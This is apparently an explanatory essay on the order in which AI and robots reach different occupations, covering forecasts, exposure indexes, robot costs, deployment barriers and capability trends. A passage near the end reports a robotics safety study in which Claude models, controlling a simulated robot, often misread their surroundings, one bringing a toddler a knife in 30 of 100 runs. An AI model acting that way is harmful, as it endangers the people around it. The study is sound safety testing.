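| Occupation | Probability in 2013 | What machines do now |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 0.99 | 67% observed exposure to Claude |
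| Taxi drivers | 0.89 | driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | driverless trucks haul freight on some routes |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | highest observed exposure to Claude, 75% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | highest score on Microsoft's chatbot measure |
| Hand packers | 0.38 | existing robots can do 97% of the work |
| Application software developers | 0.042 | software development is among the main uses of Claude |
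| Writers and authors | 0.038 | third on Microsoft's chatbot measure |

The forecast was good for data entry, reasonable for driving, and poor for most work with words and code. Programmers and application developers do similar work, yet their forecast probabilities of automation differ by a factor of 11. The forecast gave technical writers a probability of 0.89 and other writers 0.038.

Frey and Osborne partly anticipated this, suggesting that algorithms might one day learn to write programs from large databases of code. But none of the nine variables in their classifier measures how much data exists about a job, so its predictions could not reflect this factor.

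High-risk occupations also required more manual dexterity than low-risk ones, with average ratings of 36 and 22, although dexterity was supposed to be a bottleneck to automation. Originality averaged 32 in high-risk occupations and 51 in low-risk ones. Frey and Osborne therefore predicted two waves of automation. The first would affect transport, office and production workers, followed by a slowdown while engineers worked on perception and manipulation. The second would affect jobs that depend on creative and social intelligence. LLMs reached many of those jobs while engineers were still working on the perception and manipulation problems that were supposed to cause the slowdown.

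*Will AI replace your job?*, a 2025 analysis by Wynne and Derr for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities with how each occupation's employment growth changed between 2003–2013 and 2013–2023. It found no correlation. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because a decade was the short end of the period Frey and Osborne had in mind, and they had left out wages, regulation and public resistance. More important for the order of automation, the analysis also found little correlation between the probabilities and Felten and colleagues' language scores, though telemarketers are near the top of both.

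Ten years after the original paper, Frey and Osborne revised their view in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They accepted that AI could now do many social tasks online, and creative work that recombines existing ideas. They still considered physical work in unstructured places fairly safe. They also doubted that larger models would extend automation much further or make conceptual leaps. Those doubts now look too pessimistic given AI's results in mathematics, although new training methods contributed to those results along with larger models.

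### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers made similar mistakes. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in spring 2016 about 32 milestones, with each respondent judging only some of them. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported when the average reached 50%.

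| Milestone | Forecast date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | missed |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | early; OpenAI's Codex wrote short Python programs in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | early; LLMs could do this by 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | roughly on time, on some routes |
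| Prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | decades early, though people still choose most of the problems |

The researchers expected AI to do laundry before it could write simple programs, and to write simple programs before essays. They also expected a robot to be able to assemble any LEGO set from its instructions by late 2024, but that date, too, passed without one that could.

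After ChatGPT, AI researchers changed their forecasts of when AI would be able to do various tasks, but they didn't fully correct the order and still expected robots to wire houses before AI could do original mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could build a system for it within a year, whether or not the lab chose to. The combined forecast was 17 years until AI could feasibly install the electrical wiring in a new home, 22 until it could prove publishable theorems, and 27 until it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem.

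The survey also asked some respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77.

Dates from such surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. Some respondents gave the year in which an event would reach a certain probability, and others gave the probability for a certain year. The first group forecast that machines would outperform people at every task in 17 years, and the second group forecast 34. But wording is unlikely to explain why the forecasts were too early for laundry and much too late for mathematics. A more likely reason is that the researchers ranked tasks by how hard people find them.

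### Moravec's paradox

In a 1988 passage that Frey and Osborne quote, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is known as Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks people find easy tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa.

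The usual explanation is evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them very good at it. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy because the brain does most of the work unconsciously. Algebra is too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain for it, so people are fairly bad at it compared with what is possible, and a machine doesn't have to be very good to beat them.

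Schaal (2025) uses a refinement by Erdil that makes this easier to test in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*. If evolution has worked on a skill for long enough, nearly everyone should be good at it, so large differences between people suggest that evolution hasn't perfected the skill. Almost any adult can pick up a cup, but few can prove a theorem, so machines should overtake people at proving theorems first.

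This fits mathematics, chess and laundry, but there are exceptions. People also differ little at trivial tasks, such as pressing a lift button, and machines can do those easily. Recognizing everyday objects is an ancient skill that nearly everyone shares, yet software became good at it in the 2010s, well before it could write a decent essay. Ordinary conversation is another exception, since almost every child learns to talk. Defenders of the theory can reply that speech is much more recent than eyesight, but that doesn't explain object recognition.

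### An index built on the paradox

Schaal turned the theory into exposure scores for American occupations. Three LLMs rated the tasks in O\*NET from 0 to 2 on each of four factors:

- **performance variance (*PV*):** how much people differ at the task
- **data abundance (*DA*):** how much training data exists for it
- **tacit knowledge (*TK*):** whether it depends on know-how that people can't easily put into words
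- **algorithmic gap (*AG*):** whether the human brain has a built-in advantage at it, as it does in controlling the body

A higher rating is meant to indicate easier automation. The score for occupation *j* is

*E*(*j*) = Σ *w* × 0.25 × (*PV* + *TK* + *DA* + *AG*) / Σ *w*,

where the sums run over its tasks, and *w* is 2 for a core task and 1 for any other. Suppose a job has one core task with ratings of 2, 1, 2 and 2, and one minor task with ratings of 0, 1, 0 and 0. The tasks average 1.75 and 0.25, so the job scores (2 × 1.75 + 0.25) / 3 = 1.25.

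Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers rank highest for exposure on Schaal's index, while riggers, power-line installers and quarry rock splitters rank lowest. By broad category, management, STEM and science jobs are the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs are the least. In 2023, however, AI researchers most often named computing and science jobs as the last to be automated.

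Schaal's index has a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, even though he never asked the LLMs about saving time. When he compared the index with nine older measures at once, a higher Frey and Osborne probability was associated with a lower score on his index.

Schaal hopes that an index based on theory will last longer than one based on what current models can do. The index's agreement with recent measures is weak evidence for this so far, because he built it after LLMs had shown what they were good at. The LLMs that did the rating were probably also trained on a lot of text about AI's strengths. His instructions gave debugging software as an example of a task with plentiful data, and he acknowledges that such examples may have raised the scores of similar jobs.

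Tacit knowledge works in the opposite direction from the other three factors. Well-paid jobs tend to involve more know-how that is hard to put into words, which should protect them, but they also involve more of the data-rich tasks at which people differ widely. Averaging the four factors hides this conflict. Schaal suggests that tacit knowledge may protect senior workers more than junior ones, who have had less time to acquire it.

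### Text is plentiful and records of movement are scarce

Training data explains AI's success with language better than evolution does. According to Frey and Osborne, reading the text used to train an LLM would take a thousand human lifetimes. People had already written that text for other reasons, and much of it was online.

Nobody had kept a record of movement comparable to the text used to train language models. A video shows someone tying a shoelace, but not how hard each finger pulls. Getting better examples usually requires a person to guide a robot through the task, one attempt at a time. The start-up Physical Intelligence trained its robot model π0 (2024) on about 10,000 hours of robot data, a very large collection at the time but equal to only about 14 months of continuous movement.

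If the data explanation is right, machines will first learn work that leaves detailed records, such as translation. The United Nations publishes documents in six languages, and *The Future of Employment* describes how Google used them to check and improve its translation software. Programmers have also produced huge collections of code, whereas plumbing leaves few detailed records of how the work is done.

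But the amount of existing data can't be the whole explanation, because AI can sometimes produce its own. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had probably played about 100 million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee's life, according to Grace and colleagues. It could learn from these games because the rules of Go are exact and a program can tell who won. Similarly, an AI system can run code to see whether it works, or have software check a proof. This helps explain the fast progress in mathematics, where written proofs are much scarcer than ordinary text.

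Robots can practise in simulation too, but simulations never exactly reproduce the physical world, where cloth bunches up and wet plates slip. Frey and Osborne point out that artificial scenes carry over the assumptions and gaps of the data behind them. For example, if nobody thought to include a snowman in the road, a self-driving car trained in those scenes may not respond correctly to one.

### Costly mistakes and slow hardware

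Physical mistakes are also harder to undo. If ChatGPT invents a reference in an essay, the writer can delete it, but nobody can reverse a fatal crash. Frey and Osborne argue that this makes people much more cautious about AI in the physical world, especially in public places. Rare events add to the risk because there are too many kinds for the training data to include them all.

If this explanation is right, physical automation should start where mistakes do little harm or where engineers can simplify the surroundings. When Frey and Osborne wrote their reappraisal, self-driving vehicles worked mainly in places such as harbours, mines and warehouses. Amazon had guided its warehouse robots with stickers on the floor. Engineers can sometimes avoid the hard part of a job altogether. Electric street lights, for example, removed the need to climb lampposts with a torch, so nobody had to build a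 robot to do it.

The harm that mistakes can cause explains long delays between a demonstration and a working service, but it doesn't explain the laundry forecast, since a badly folded shirt hurts nobody. The amount of harm probably matters less than whether someone can catch the mistake in time. A lawyer can use an LLM for work as serious as drafting a contract because there is time to correct the draft before anyone signs it, while a passenger can't review a car's decision to brake before it takes effect.

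Hardware causes further delay. A company can offer a new language model to millions of people on the day it is ready, but it has to build, deliver and repair every robot. *The Future of Employment* reported that robot prices had been falling by about 10% a year. It predicted that industrial robots that then cost $100,000 to $150,000 would cost about half as much a decade later.

Price affects how quickly robots spread, but it can't explain why they lack skill. In 2024, Stanford researchers built a two-armed robot called Mobile ALOHA for about $32,000. It could cook and clean when a person steered its arms, but it could do far less by itself. This suggests that for many chores, the robot lacked good enough control software rather than good enough hardware. Work that depends on a sensitive touch still requires better hardware.

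### Why cars came before household robots

Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, while household robots that can reliably tidy an unfamiliar home are still in development. Two of the explanations don't account for this order. Driving and tidying a bedroom both rely on eyesight that evolved long ago, so evolution gives little reason to expect driving to be automated first. Driving mistakes can also kill people, while a household robot's mistakes are usually less serious, so the danger of errors would lead us to expect household robots first.

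AI reached driving before housework largely because of data and hardware. A car can record camera footage and the driver's actions on every ordinary trip, and carmakers had already fitted many models with controls that a computer could operate. Roads also have lanes, signs and detailed maps, while each home is arranged differently.

Driving is also a simpler kind of movement than housework. The software mostly has to choose a direction and a speed that avoid hitting things, whereas a household robot has to touch nearly everything, using hands with many joints to coordinate. Evolution may partly explain why touch is so hard to reproduce, but it doesn't explain why driving came before housework.

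AI seems to have reached language work before physical work mainly because language data is easier to collect and the results are easier to check. The harm mistakes can cause in physical work and the slow spread of hardware have lengthened the gap.

### Robot control in late 2026

Developers are now trying to make up for the shortage of robot data by starting with models trained on data from the web. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces commands for the robot's motors. Google DeepMind built an early example, RT-2 (2023), by taking a model of images and text and training it further on robot demonstrations. RT-2 outputs each movement as a short string of numbers for how far to shift and turn the gripper and how far to close it.

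In situations that the robot data didn't cover, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the previous model. It could work out that a rock would make a good improvised hammer, which it must have learned from the web. But its physical skills were still limited to those in the robot data. This suggests that robots can learn which action to take from web data much more easily than they can learn how to perform it.

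Later models have worked outside the laboratory. In 2025, robots running Physical Intelligence's π0.5 cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the model's training data, though not reliably. General-purpose models now also direct robots. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025), one model plans the steps of a task and another turns each step into movement.

LLMs that plan a robot's actions can fail even when they don't have to control a hand. In 2025, the company Andon Labs had several LLMs direct a robot vacuum cleaner through the tasks involved in delivering butter in an office. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people averaged 95%.

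Full household chores are harder for robots. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 competition, set 50 everyday tasks in a simulated home and supplied 10,000 human demonstrations to learn from. The winning entry scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Those results are about a year old, and newer models probably do better. But in Anthropic's robot index from autumn 2026, most of the work robots could do was still confined to limited settings.

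Long chores are difficult partly because small failure rates add up. If a robot gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing a 20-step chore is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

To finish a 20-step task nine times out of ten, a robot would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. It could be less accurate on each step if it noticed its mistakes and tried again. AI systems that write code can already do this by running a program, seeing the error and fixing it. A robot can pick up a dropped sock and try again, but some physical mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone.

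## Which physical jobs can robots take over first?

Robots will probably take over packing in large warehouses and taxi driving before they take over dishwashing, most welding or nursing. Capability alone doesn't explain this order. Robot arms have welded car bodies for decades, and a humanoid robot has loaded a dishwasher, but builders still hire welders and restaurants still hire dishwashers. Even when a robot can do the main task in a job, four filters affect whether it can take over the job:

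1. how predictable the workplace is
2. what the robot costs compared with the worker's wages
3. how much of the surrounding work the robot can also do
4. what regulators and customers will accept

| Job | Workplace | Cost against wages | Surrounding work | Rules and customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packer | orderly in large warehouses | one of the few jobs where robots can compete | small; robots can do 97% of the job | few obstacles |
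| Taxi driver | busy roads, but with maps and lanes | uncertain, though a car can work most of the day | small | permits needed |
| Dishwasher | crowded, but the same kitchen every night | low wages are hard to beat | pans, cutlery, floors, bins | few obstacles |
| Welder | anything from a car plant to a building site | about five times the cost of a worker | moving parts, climbing, checking | inspection rules for structural welds |
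| Nurse | different with every patient | high wages, but no capable robot to buy | most of the job | licensing, and patients who want a person |

A good result on one filter rarely makes up for a bad result on another. For example, hospitals could afford an expensive robot that replaced a nurse, but nobody sells one.

### Predictable workplaces

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated how close robots were to real use on 14 tasks. Three of the tasks consist mainly of getting around, such as delivering food, and companies were at least piloting robots for all three. The other 11 involve handling objects, and only warehouse picking had reached the pilot stage.

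Predictability can't be the whole reason, because streets are in many ways less predictable than kitchens. Rivière and Denain point out that moving through a space allows larger errors than handling objects. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Taxi driving therefore does better on this filter than the variety of traffic would suggest.

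Warehouses suit robots because the owner can arrange the space around the machine. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets, works at close to human speed in an area without people. When it can't handle an item, it signals for a person. Anthropic classes 34% of American working time as exposed to robots. The investor Palihapitiya (2026) reports in *Physical AI* that robots could do about two-thirds of that work only in spaces built for them. The remaining third, about 11% of working time, is work they could do in less specialized places.

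Robots can take over the same skill sooner in workplaces where the work varies less. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels in three months for ten commercial clients, and 99% passed the quality check. Towels in a commercial laundry are nearly identical, while a household's washing includes jeans, fitted sheets and shirts that are inside out. Workplaces differ even more in welding, since a car plant brings each joint to the same spot thousands of times a day, while a building site changes every week.

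Dishwashing jobs are somewhere in between. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, has shown its robot loading plates and glasses, adding detergent and starting the machine. It worked about 40% more slowly than a person and didn't handle cutlery. Rivière and Denain also note that nobody has tested how such robots cope with dried food or a nearly full rack. A restaurant kitchen makes the job somewhat easier because the plates and the machine are the same every night, though the dirt still varies.

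### What a robot costs per job

Anthropic's robot study also compared costs. As the translator 中村 (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, explains, it estimated the annual cost of having robots do the same amount of work as a person. The estimate covers buying and installing the machines, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. A simple version of the sum is

annual cost = (purchase + installation) / years of use + upkeep and power + supervision.

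A hypothetical robot that costs $60,000 to buy and $120,000 to install, and lasts six years, works out to $30,000 a year. Upkeep and power add $5,000 a year and supervision adds $10,000, bringing the total to $45,000. That makes the robot slightly more expensive than a worker who costs $40,000 a year. If the robot also does only two-thirds as much work, matching the worker's output costs $67,500 a year.

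Speed matters less when a robot can work long hours. Figure's humanoid sorted packages at about a quarter of an average worker's speed in an hour-long demonstration. At that speed, a robot working 20 hours a day, seven days a week, would do 35 hours of a person's work a week, close to a full-time job. It could work those hours in a warehouse that runs through the night, but not in a restaurant that serves only dinner.

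Robots are cost-competitive for tasks that fill only 0.3% of American working time, according to Anthropic. That is less than a hundredth of the work that robots can do in at least one setting. Packing is one of the tasks where robots can compete on cost. For welding, 최 reports that robots cost about five times as much as people once they also have to do the surrounding work.

A further 20% fall in robot prices would raise the cost-competitive share only from 0.3% to 0.8%. Palihapitiya reports that costs would have to fall by about 70% for it to reach 10%. A 70% fall would make robots competitive where they now cost up to 3.3 times as much as a worker. Robots can do 34% of the work, so for the other 24%, which is most of what they can do, they must now cost more than 3.3 times as much as a worker.

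Nobody measured the costs in actual workplaces. 中村 notes that Anthropic's model Claude estimated both the costs and the robots' abilities. The exact figure of 0.3% therefore deserves little trust, but even if robots cost 20% less than Claude estimated, the share would still be below 1%.

By a rough estimate, a humanoid robot at list price would cost more than a human dishwasher. Rivière and Denain give $130,000 for one of Figure's humanoids, which is $26,000 a year over an assumed five years. If the robot works the same hours as a person but is 40% slower, a full dishwasher's output would cost about $43,000 a year. American dishwashers earn a little over $30,000. The robot's figure excludes installation, repairs and the wages of someone to wash the forks.

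The robot maker Unitree sells a cheaper humanoid, the G1, for $13,500, which is less than half a dishwasher's yearly pay. But when the company MindOn used a G1 to water plants, the robot poured some of the water onto the leaves and the floor. A low price doesn't help much with work like this until the robot can do the job without someone standing beside it.

### Forty years or ten?

Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year, and Anthropic calculates that if this continues, robots will take 40 years to become cost-competitive for 10% of job tasks. That would require prices to fall by 70%, which matches 40 years of 3% declines (0.97^40 is about 0.30).

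The result depends heavily on the 3%. If a robot now costs *r* times as much as the worker, and its cost falls by a fraction *d* each year, it reaches parity after

*t* = ln *r* / −ln(1 − *d*) years.

| Robot's cost today | Falling 3% a year | Falling 8% a year | Falling 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the worker's | 7 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 3 times | 36 years | 13 years | 7 years |
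| 5 times, as for welding | 53 years | 19 years | 10 years |

The middle column is close to Anthropic's fastest scenario. In that scenario, as Palihapitiya describes it, costs eventually fall up to four times as fast as in the past, and the share reaches 10% around 2040. A 70% fall in 14 years averages about 8% a year. Frey and Osborne forecast in 2013 that robot prices would halve in a decade, which is about 7% a year. That is more than double the trend Anthropic uses, so researchers have been too hopeful about this before.

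The calculation holds wages fixed. If wages rose by 1% a year while robot costs fell by 3%, a robot that now costs three times as much as a worker would cost the same as the worker in 27 years instead of 36. But rising wages would also make installation and supervision more expensive, because people do that work.

The robot's price is also only part of the cost: $10,000 of the $45,000 annual total in the invented example. A 3% fall in that price lowers the total by less than 1%. If nothing else got cheaper, the price would have to halve for the robot to match the $40,000 worker, which would take 23 years at 3% a year. Cutting the installation cost by a quarter, from $120,000 to $90,000, would have the same effect immediately. The 40-year estimate is reasonable if the future resembles the past, but it is little help in predicting what happens if robots become much easier to install.

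### The same gap in computer vision

Economists had already found that automating much of the work AI could do would not save money. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues studied computer vision, software that interprets images. They estimated the cost of building and running a sufficiently accurate system for each visual task, then compared it with the wages of the people doing the task. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks.

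They give the example of a small bakery. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients, which a camera and a trained model could do. With five bakers who each earn $48,000, the most the bakery could save is

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year,

far less than the system would cost. A company with 1,000 bakers could save $2.88 million a year with much the same software. The order of automation therefore depends on the employer as well as the occupation. A packer in a giant distribution centre is likely to meet a robot long before a packer in the back room of a shop, although both have the same exposure score.

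Computer vision passed the cost test for 23% of exposed work, compared with less than 1% for robots. The two studies use different methods, so the exact ratio means little, but the direction of the difference makes sense because copying software is much cheaper than building robots.

The 23% figure is probably out of date, because Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a firm would have to adapt a model to each task using examples of that task. General-purpose models can now judge many kinds of image from a written instruction. This removes much of that expense, though the bakery would still have to mount the camera and act on the results. Robots could also become cheaper to deploy if a general model made it unnecessary to program each one separately.

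### The rest of the job

A robot that can do only the main task may save very little labour. Welders also align heavy parts, climb ladders to awkward joints and inspect the finished weld. If a person still has to do those tasks, the employer pays for both the person and the robot, even if the robot welds perfectly. To automate the whole job, the employer also needs lifting equipment, a moving platform and an inspection system, which explains most of the fivefold cost.

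Car plants avoid this problem because the production line brings each part into position. That is why welders were among the workers who lost the most jobs to industrial robots, even though welders in other settings are still far from being replaced.

Packers have much less surrounding work. Even in a warehouse, though, the labor saved depends on how much of the task the robot covers. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring the robot to the right container. One employee could probably do this for several robots, which would leave little work for people. If each robot needed its own attendant, the labor saving would disappear.

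Taxi drivers mostly drive, but they also help with luggage, clean the car and deal with passengers who are ill or lost. A driverless taxi company can move the cleaning to a depot and have remote staff answer questions, but it can't easily help a wheelchair user get from the front door to the car. Most rides don't need this help, so a company can run a profitable service without it and leave the other rides to human drivers.

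Hospitals, by contrast, still need almost as many nurses after they get delivery robots. Aethon's T3 robots already find their way around hospitals with several floors, which can save staff some walking, but fetching supplies is a small part of nursing. Nurses still have to assess patients, give drugs and notice when something has changed.

### Regulators and customers

The 0.3% and 40-year figures leave out rules and preferences, which Anthropic lists as further barriers. These barriers delay automation much more in some jobs than in others. A warehouse owner who wants a packing robot has to meet workplace safety rules, but doesn't need permission from parcel recipients, and they are unlikely to care who packed their parcels.

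Driverless taxis affect other road users as well as their passengers. In California, an operator needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission before it can charge passengers. These rules can stop a service that already works and makes money. They can also change quickly, as when California replaced its ban on heavy driverless trucks with permits for testing.

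Nursing is the physical job best protected by licensing and by people's preference for human workers. American states license nurses, so a hospital that bought a capable robot would still need a licensed person to be responsible for the care. Many patients would also want a person to look after them, though this probably varies by task. Someone who wants a nurse to explain a diagnosis may prefer a robot's help using the toilet.

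Customers care less whether a person or a robot does the dishwashing or welding, because they see only the result. Building codes often require an inspector to check structural welds, but the inspector can check a robot's welds too.

### Robots in use in 2026

Actual use broadly follows the filters. Waymo, the largest American driverless taxi company, says it gave about 15 million rides in 2025. If a full-time driver gives 20 rides a day on 250 days a year, that is the work of about 3,000 drivers. Driverless trucks are much further behind. A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so the 440,000 miles that Aurora's trucks had driven by June 2026 equal a little over four years of one driver's work.

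Companies may run driverless taxis at a loss while they expand, so the use of these taxis doesn't prove that they are cheaper than taxis with drivers. Mining is a clearer commercial success. According to Rivière and Denain, companies such as Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving haul trucks, mostly on remote sites where the public doesn't go and drivers are hard to find.

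Warehouses have by far the most robots. Amazon has deployed more than a million, although Rivière and Denain note that most have limited autonomy. A robot that carries shelves along a marked floor saves a worker from walking but doesn't pack anything, so the total is a poor measure of how much packing is automated. Another indication is the revenue of Symbotic, which makes automated warehouse systems. It was about $2.8 billion in the financial year that ended in September 2026, by Palihapitiya's figures.

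Humanoids attract more attention than their numbers justify. In October 2026, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla had begun early production of its Optimus humanoid on a line meant to make a million a year. Palihapitiya calculates that at that rate, the line would match the world's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days, which implies sales below about 8,200. The million is planned capacity, so it doesn't establish how many robots Tesla will build or how many of them will be able to do useful work.

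Laboratories, universities and event organizers also buy humanoids, so the number doing paid work is smaller still, and there seems to be no reliable count. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims they match human speed and succeed 99% of the time. This is impressive because the cables bend and sag, but it is one repeated task in a factory that CATL controls.

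### The case for faster change

Installing robots is expensive partly because engineers have to program each one for its task and workplace. If one general model could control many kinds of robot and learn a new job from a few instructions, that cost would fall sharply. This would matter most to small employers, who can't spread the engineering cost over hundreds of workers.

An experiment at Anthropic supports part of this argument. In August 2025, teams of staff who weren't robotics experts tried to get a robot dog to perform a series of tasks, with or without help from Claude. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7, working without help, had done everything the human teams had managed, about 20 times faster than the fastest team. They add that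 language models are still far from solving robotics. The result suggests that the programming part of installation could become very cheap, but it doesn't make safety barriers, conveyors or grippers any cheaper.

General models also seem to be getting better at the movements themselves. The Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones to compare a general model, given extra training on each task, with models trained for only one task. The general model did at least as well on nearly every task. Figure says that adding video of people to its robot's training raised the share of tasks the robot fully completed in 30 unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which OpenAI's Astra, a model not made for robots, beat the best specialized robot models at handling objects.

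Completing 56% of tasks is large progress, but it is still far from saving an employer money. Someone would have to identify the other 44% and finish or redo them. The figure also comes from the company that sells the robot. Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is that robots' skills transfer poorly to new objects and places. General-purpose control has also not yet been shown to beat purpose-built machines on cost.

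Supervision could be the hardest expense to cut. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models the same everyday situations as written questions and as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing but often misunderstood their surroundings in the simulations. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose situations likely to expose failures, so these aren't accident rates. Even so, a care home or restaurant would want a person watching a robot that might do this, and paying that person would reduce any savings from using the robot.

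Past forecasts that proved wrong are another reason for caution. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who in 2005 expected one in every Korean household by 2020. Robots then could not work in an unfamiliar home even half the time, so these failures are only modest evidence against today's forecasts.

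Costs will probably fall faster than 3% a year, because that trend comes mostly from machines that engineers had to program one by one. A steady 15% annual fall would need cheaper installation, cheaper hardware and less supervision together, and so far there is good evidence only for cheaper programming, which is one part of installation. Cheaper programming would help small welding shops, which make short runs of different parts and can't justify days of an engineer's time for each part. It would help restaurants less, because a robot there still has to handle greasy pans and cost less than a dishwasher's wage. It would help hospitals very little.

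## Can capability trends predict which occupations come next?

Trends in AI capability have predicted quite well how fast AI improves at one kind of work. They are much worse at predicting the order in which it reaches occupations, because a trend is only part of what such a forecast needs:

1. a trend in AI's results on some set of test problems
2. a link from the test problems to real tasks
3. a link from those tasks to whole occupations

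Suppose AI's score on a set of accounting problems rises from 40% to 80% in a year. To predict what this means for bookkeepers, a forecaster has to know whether an AI that solves those problems can also sort out a real firm's accounts when half the receipts are missing, and how much of a bookkeeper's week goes on such work. A mistake about either can distort the forecast more than a mistake about the trend.

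In *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (2021), Tolan and colleagues made an early attempt to connect AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, to jobs. They linked 328 benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 59 tasks that recur across occupations. Using abilities as the intermediate step let them score tasks for which nobody had built an AI system. But they measured how much research each benchmark attracted, not how well AI did on it. Researchers may work on a problem because AI is improving quickly at it or because progress has stalled, so research activity is a weak substitute for a capability trend.

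### Time horizons across kinds of work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared time horizons in several kinds of work, mostly using scores that others had published.

For each AI system, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length:

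*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's own software tests *β* averages about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A system with a horizon of 100 minutes would then succeed at 88% of 10-minute tasks, 50% of 100-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks. METR adds a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

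For some benchmarks, METR had only an overall score, which isn't enough to work out both *h* and *β*. It assumed that *β* was 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce the score. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark take 10 minutes, half take 40, and a system gets 30% right. The formula gives a horizon of about 7 minutes, shorter than any task in the benchmark. If *β* were 1.2, the horizon would be about 10 minutes.

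| Kind of work | Horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | not directly comparable | about 20 months |

METR put computer use about two years behind software. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so it would take about 23 months to close if each doubling took four months, and more than nine years if each took 20 months. Some of the lag may have come from clumsy tools, since 75% of the failures examined on one benchmark were attributed to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubts that clumsy tools explain the poor results on a second benchmark, where the AI could read the web page's code.

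The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, but METR found exceptions. For example, the length of a video had little effect on whether AI could answer questions about it. Physical work probably has many more exceptions. Carrying a crate across a warehouse takes a person longer than threading a needle, but it is far easier for a robot.

Tesla's cars are also the only physical system with a trend in METR's comparison, which has no trends for robots that pack, weld or clean. METR says its benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

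Tesla's trend is a poor guide even for drivers. Waymo was already running driverless taxis while Tesla's system was improving at this rate, so anyone who had used Tesla's trend to predict when the first driverless taxis would arrive would have predicted too late a date.

A driverless taxi must also succeed far more than half the time. If failures happen at random, on average every *M* hours, the chance of driving for an hour without one is e^(−1/*M*). A 99.99% chance requires an *M* of about 10,000 hours. If a system starts with an *M* of 10 hours and doubles it every 20 months, it would take almost 17 years to reach 10,000.

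### What happened to the software trend

METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the software horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and there were signs that it had sped up to doubling every four months in 2024. The horizon was then around 100 minutes. It would reach a 40-hour working week in late 2027 at the slower rate, or in autumn 2026 at the faster one.

The faster forecast was right. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. A forecaster in early 2025 could have predicted the timing of a 24-fold increase to within a few months,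 but only by extrapolating the short recent trend instead of the long one.

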